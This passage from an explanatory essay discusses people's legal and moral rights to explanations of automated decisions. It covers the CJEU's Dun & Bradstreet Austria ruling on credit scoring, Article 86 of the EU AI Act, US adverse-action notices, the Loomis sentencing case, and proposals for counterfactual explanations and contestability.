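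The legal scholar Johann Laux offered a different reply in 2023. He accepts that overseers are fallible and wants institutions designed accordingly, for example by having several people decide together, limiting how long they serve and requiring them to justify their decisions. His approach develops Green's proposal more than it refutes it, since both put the burden on the institution.

A stronger reply is that in an appeal, the affected person can help the reviewer find errors by supplying facts the system never had and pointing out where to look. Suppose a bank's system refuses 300 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. An officer who spends five minutes on every refusal needs 25 hours. If only 60 applicants contest the decision, she can spend 25 minutes on each in the same total time, and she has their own accounts of what went wrong. But if only 30 of those 60 were wrongly refused, the other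 20 who were wrongly refused get no review. They may not have known they had a case, so it matters what the bank tells the people it refuses.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). Her attempts to find out why led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main European judgment on what someone in her position may demand to know.

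D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Its information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the real assessment was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that D&B had not explained the score. D&B had still disclosed nothing more when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city replied that the company had done enough.

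She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to determine what information D&B had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

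Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people cannot properly state their point of view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and must show people which of their data the system used. It is required even when the system is complex.

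For the same reason, the company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. Suppose D&B had written to CK: "We used your age and address. You scored 41 and needed 50. Your address lowered your score by 15 points, because many people in your area have failed to pay their bills." This invented letter would let her reply that she has moved, or that her neighbours' unpaid bills don't show whether she pays hers. A formula with 40 weights might contain the same information, but she would probably never find it.

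The court added that in a case like this the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, meaning a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. In the invented example, she would have scored 56 and received the contract if her address had not counted against her.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a language model wrote a plausible explanation for refusing CK without access to the scoring program, that explanation would not satisfy Article 15. D&B also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable one it had described to her.

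CK can't tell from the letter alone whether its explanation is true. If the material needed to check it includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this procedure. But an official can't check the explanation by reading a large neural network, and would have to change CK's address and run the model again. The procedure will protect people only if authorities have the staff to run such tests.

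### When a person decides with AI advice

The judgment concerns automated decisions, so if a loan officer really makes up her own mind after seeing a score, the applicant has no clear right under Article 15 of the GDPR to learn how the score affected the officer's decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main points of the decision. The right applies if an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

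An opinion piece from AlgoSoc questioned what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. Article 86's most important addition is that it also covers decisions that are not based solely on automated processing. In other respects it is narrower, applying only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device normally falls under Annex I instead, so the patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

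Its wording also leaves room for disagreement about how much the person must learn. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. It should therefore cover the system's purpose, the specific data used, and how these led to the outcome. A bank might prefer to say that it "considered a credit score along with other information", which describes the system's role in a way but gives the applicant nothing to challenge. The CJEU's reasoning about Article 15 suggests that the court would agree with BEUC.

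Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and they did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for systems already in use may also cover Article 86. If someone relies on the article before then, the bank will probably raise both points.

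### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a program made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement, known as an adverse-action notice, of the specific principal reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the age of her car as an example.

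However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it has some freedom in selecting the reasons. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can, among other methods, compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

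The two methods can give different answers. For example, the bank awards one point for each $1,000 of income and two for each year in the present job, and subtracts one for each $1,000 of debt. The applicant scored 34 points and needed 39. The averages below are invented.

| | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 6 | −12 | 34 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 41 | 10 | −12 | 39 |
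| Average of all applicants | 55 | 8 | −16 | 47 |

The applicant falls furthest short on years in the job, by 4 points, when compared with people who only just passed. Compared with the average applicant, she falls furthest short on income, by 15 points. A notice could truthfully give either as the main reason, just as a feature attribution can change with the choice of comparison patient. The first comparison is more useful to her because she needs only to reach the pass mark.

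The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain, and can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real reason is more specific. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so it is worth checking the status of the circulars before citing them. The circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which impose the duty to give specific reasons, so a change in guidance does not remove that duty.

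### A secret score at sentencing

American courts have accepted much less in criminal cases. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and mentioned the high risk when explaining the sentence. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the accuracy of the scores.

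The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could check the information that went into the scores, which came from public records and his own answers. It also found that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it restricted future use. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must also carry five warnings:

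- The company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies had raised the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

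Loomis could have spotted a conviction that wasn't his, but not a factor that was weighted too heavily. The warnings don't make up for this, because they give the judge a reason to doubt the score but no way to know whether it is too high or too low for this defendant, or by how much. Participants in the experiment with law school questions did no better when warned to verify the AI's advice, and a judge can't verify a secret score at all.

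The requirement of independent reasons is more valuable because the judge must say something the defendant can contest. But a judge who has seen the words "high risk" will rarely have trouble finding other reasons for a severe sentence, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she would have chosen the same sentence without the score.

It is hard to justify telling a refused borrower the principal factors behind a score but not telling a defendant who faces prison. The company's commercial interest doesn't explain the difference, since lenders have trade secrets too. The procedure in the Austrian case would have been a reasonable compromise, because the court could have examined the method in private. It might also have helped the judges, since Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

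### Why anyone is owed reasons

In an influential 2022 paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after themselves when an institution has power over them. They need to know its rules so they can plan their lives, and the reasons for its decisions so they can challenge mistakes. If the institution withholds both, they have to rely on it to get everything right.

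Huang and Grote discuss her example of Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs and failed the employers' automated personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, but reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. These facts were the basis for a discrimination claim. But a person in his position might not realise that his illness was connected to the rejection until someone told him that he was rejected because of the test.

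Vredenburgh's argument explains why a good track record isn't enough for the people affected. Suppose a lender's system decides 95% of 100,000 applications correctly. That record justifies the lender in using the system, but 5,000 people have received a wrong decision, and from the record each of them can learn only that the system is usually right. To show that their own decision was wrong, they need information about their own case.

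Critics object that this holds machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because of the applicant's accent while sincerely believing and saying that the reason was debt, and nobody examines the officer's brain to find the real reason. John Zerilli and colleagues made this double-standard objection in 2019. Huang and Grote report that later critics have extended it to institutions, arguing that a right to explanation would demand more openness than we expect of service industries, public policy or even the best science. If meeting the demand is expensive enough, organisations may go back to human decisions that are just as opaque and less accurate.

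The law does not demand a complete account of how a network produced its output, so the objection is sound only against those who do. Under the Austrian judgment, a company cannot satisfy its duty just by describing every step. CK could ask which facts counted against her and what would have changed the answer, which is roughly what she might ask of a conscientious loan officer. American law on adverse-action notices applies the same rule to decisions by people and by programs. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to both, since an applicant is equally powerless against a human official who refuses to give reasons.

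There are also good reasons to ask somewhat more of software than of people. A prejudiced officer affects only the applicants she handles, and they can try another branch, but a person with a low score from an agency like SCHUFA may face the same score at other businesses. Software is also easier to test, because a bank can change one fact and run the program again, whereas an officer given the same file a second time can't be expected to judge it without remembering the first.

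Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives also have drawbacks. Some critics would have independent institutions certify models as safe, much as regulators approve medicines, without involving individuals. Certification would protect most people better than any letter giving reasons could, but it would give a person who was wrongly refused no way to act for herself. Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend to give her one.

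### Three purposes of an explanation

Part of the dispute comes from expecting one explanation to serve several purposes. Huang and Grote separate three. Justification concerns whether an institution should use the model at all, and developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable and fair. Recourse helps a refused applicant do better next time. Contestability concerns the decision already made, and the applicant has to produce evidence that something went wrong. Huang and Grote require only that this evidence be enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision.

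Advice on recourse assumes that the decision was correct and that the bank and the applicant both want her to succeed next time. An applicant who contests a decision believes that the bank made a mistake, and the bank may prefer that she not find it. Recourse requires information about things she can change, such as her debts, while contesting discrimination requires information about things she can't easily change and the bank should not have used, such as her race. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and a bank that offers only advice on recourse has not given her the means to challenge the refusal.

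### What a counterfactual exposes and what it hides

Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records give the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The applicant with 34 points shows how much depends on which counterfactual the bank sends. Suppose she actually owes $6,000, so she should get 40 + 6 − 6 = 40 points and the loan. The table gives two mistakes that would each produce 34 points, then three other kinds of fault.

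| What went wrong | The bank would have approved the loan if... | What she can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives her debts as $12,000 | her debts had been $7,000 or less | The file is wrong |
| The file gives her debts as $12,000 | her income had been $5,000 higher | Nothing about the mistake |
| The file is right, but the program subtracts her debts twice | her debts had been $3,500 or less | Nothing about the mistake, unless she knows the formula |
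| The program deducts points for her postcode | she had lived elsewhere | The bank used her address, which may be open to challenge |
| She changed jobs only because her employer closed | she had been in her job for five and a half years | The usual pattern may not fit her, if she knows why the bank counts years |
| The model is unreliable for people in her trade | (any of these) | Nothing about the fault |

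The wording matters as well as the choice. "If your debts had been $5,000 lower" describes the same change as the first row, but it would hide the mistake because it omits the $12,000 recorded in the file.

Huang and Grote point out that a simpler remedy for wrong data is to show the applicant her file and ask whether it is correct. The GDPR already entitles her to see it. Showing her the file would reliably expose the wrong debt figure if she reads it. It would not expose the program that subtracts debts twice, which the bank has to find by testing its software. Applicants also can't be expected to discover that a model is unreliable for a whole trade. Such unreliability is a failure of justification, and inviting complaints does not discharge an institution's own duty to test the model.

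Discrimination is harder to rule out than it appears from the postcode row. Huang and Grote describe a rejected applicant who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Checking race and sex separately would not reveal this. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, there are three combinations of changes to check for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

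They propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. An applicant who suspects that her postcode mattered could ask about it directly instead of relying on the bank to mention it. The number is limited because answers can reveal private information or let someone copy the model. If the bank in the example returned the score each time, four well-chosen questions would reveal its whole formula. A larger model would require many more, so a bank using one could safely allow an applicant at least a few.

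The person contesting a decision also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers who would know the law, the model and earlier complaints. A case worker might have told Behm to ask what would have happened with a different personality test result. Such help would make the right to contest far more useful to people without money or education, who might otherwise waste their questions. Case workers would also cost much more than an automatic letter, and would hardly be worth it for a €10 phone contract unless many customers had the same complaint.

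Huang and Grote consider only decisions that a machine makes alone. When a loan officer has the final say, even a true counterfactual about the score may not explain the refusal. Correcting the applicant's debts might raise her score to 40, but the officer may have refused the loan because of news that the applicant's employer was about to close. The applicant could answer that point only if the officer disclosed it, so she needs the officer's reasons as well as an explanation of the score.
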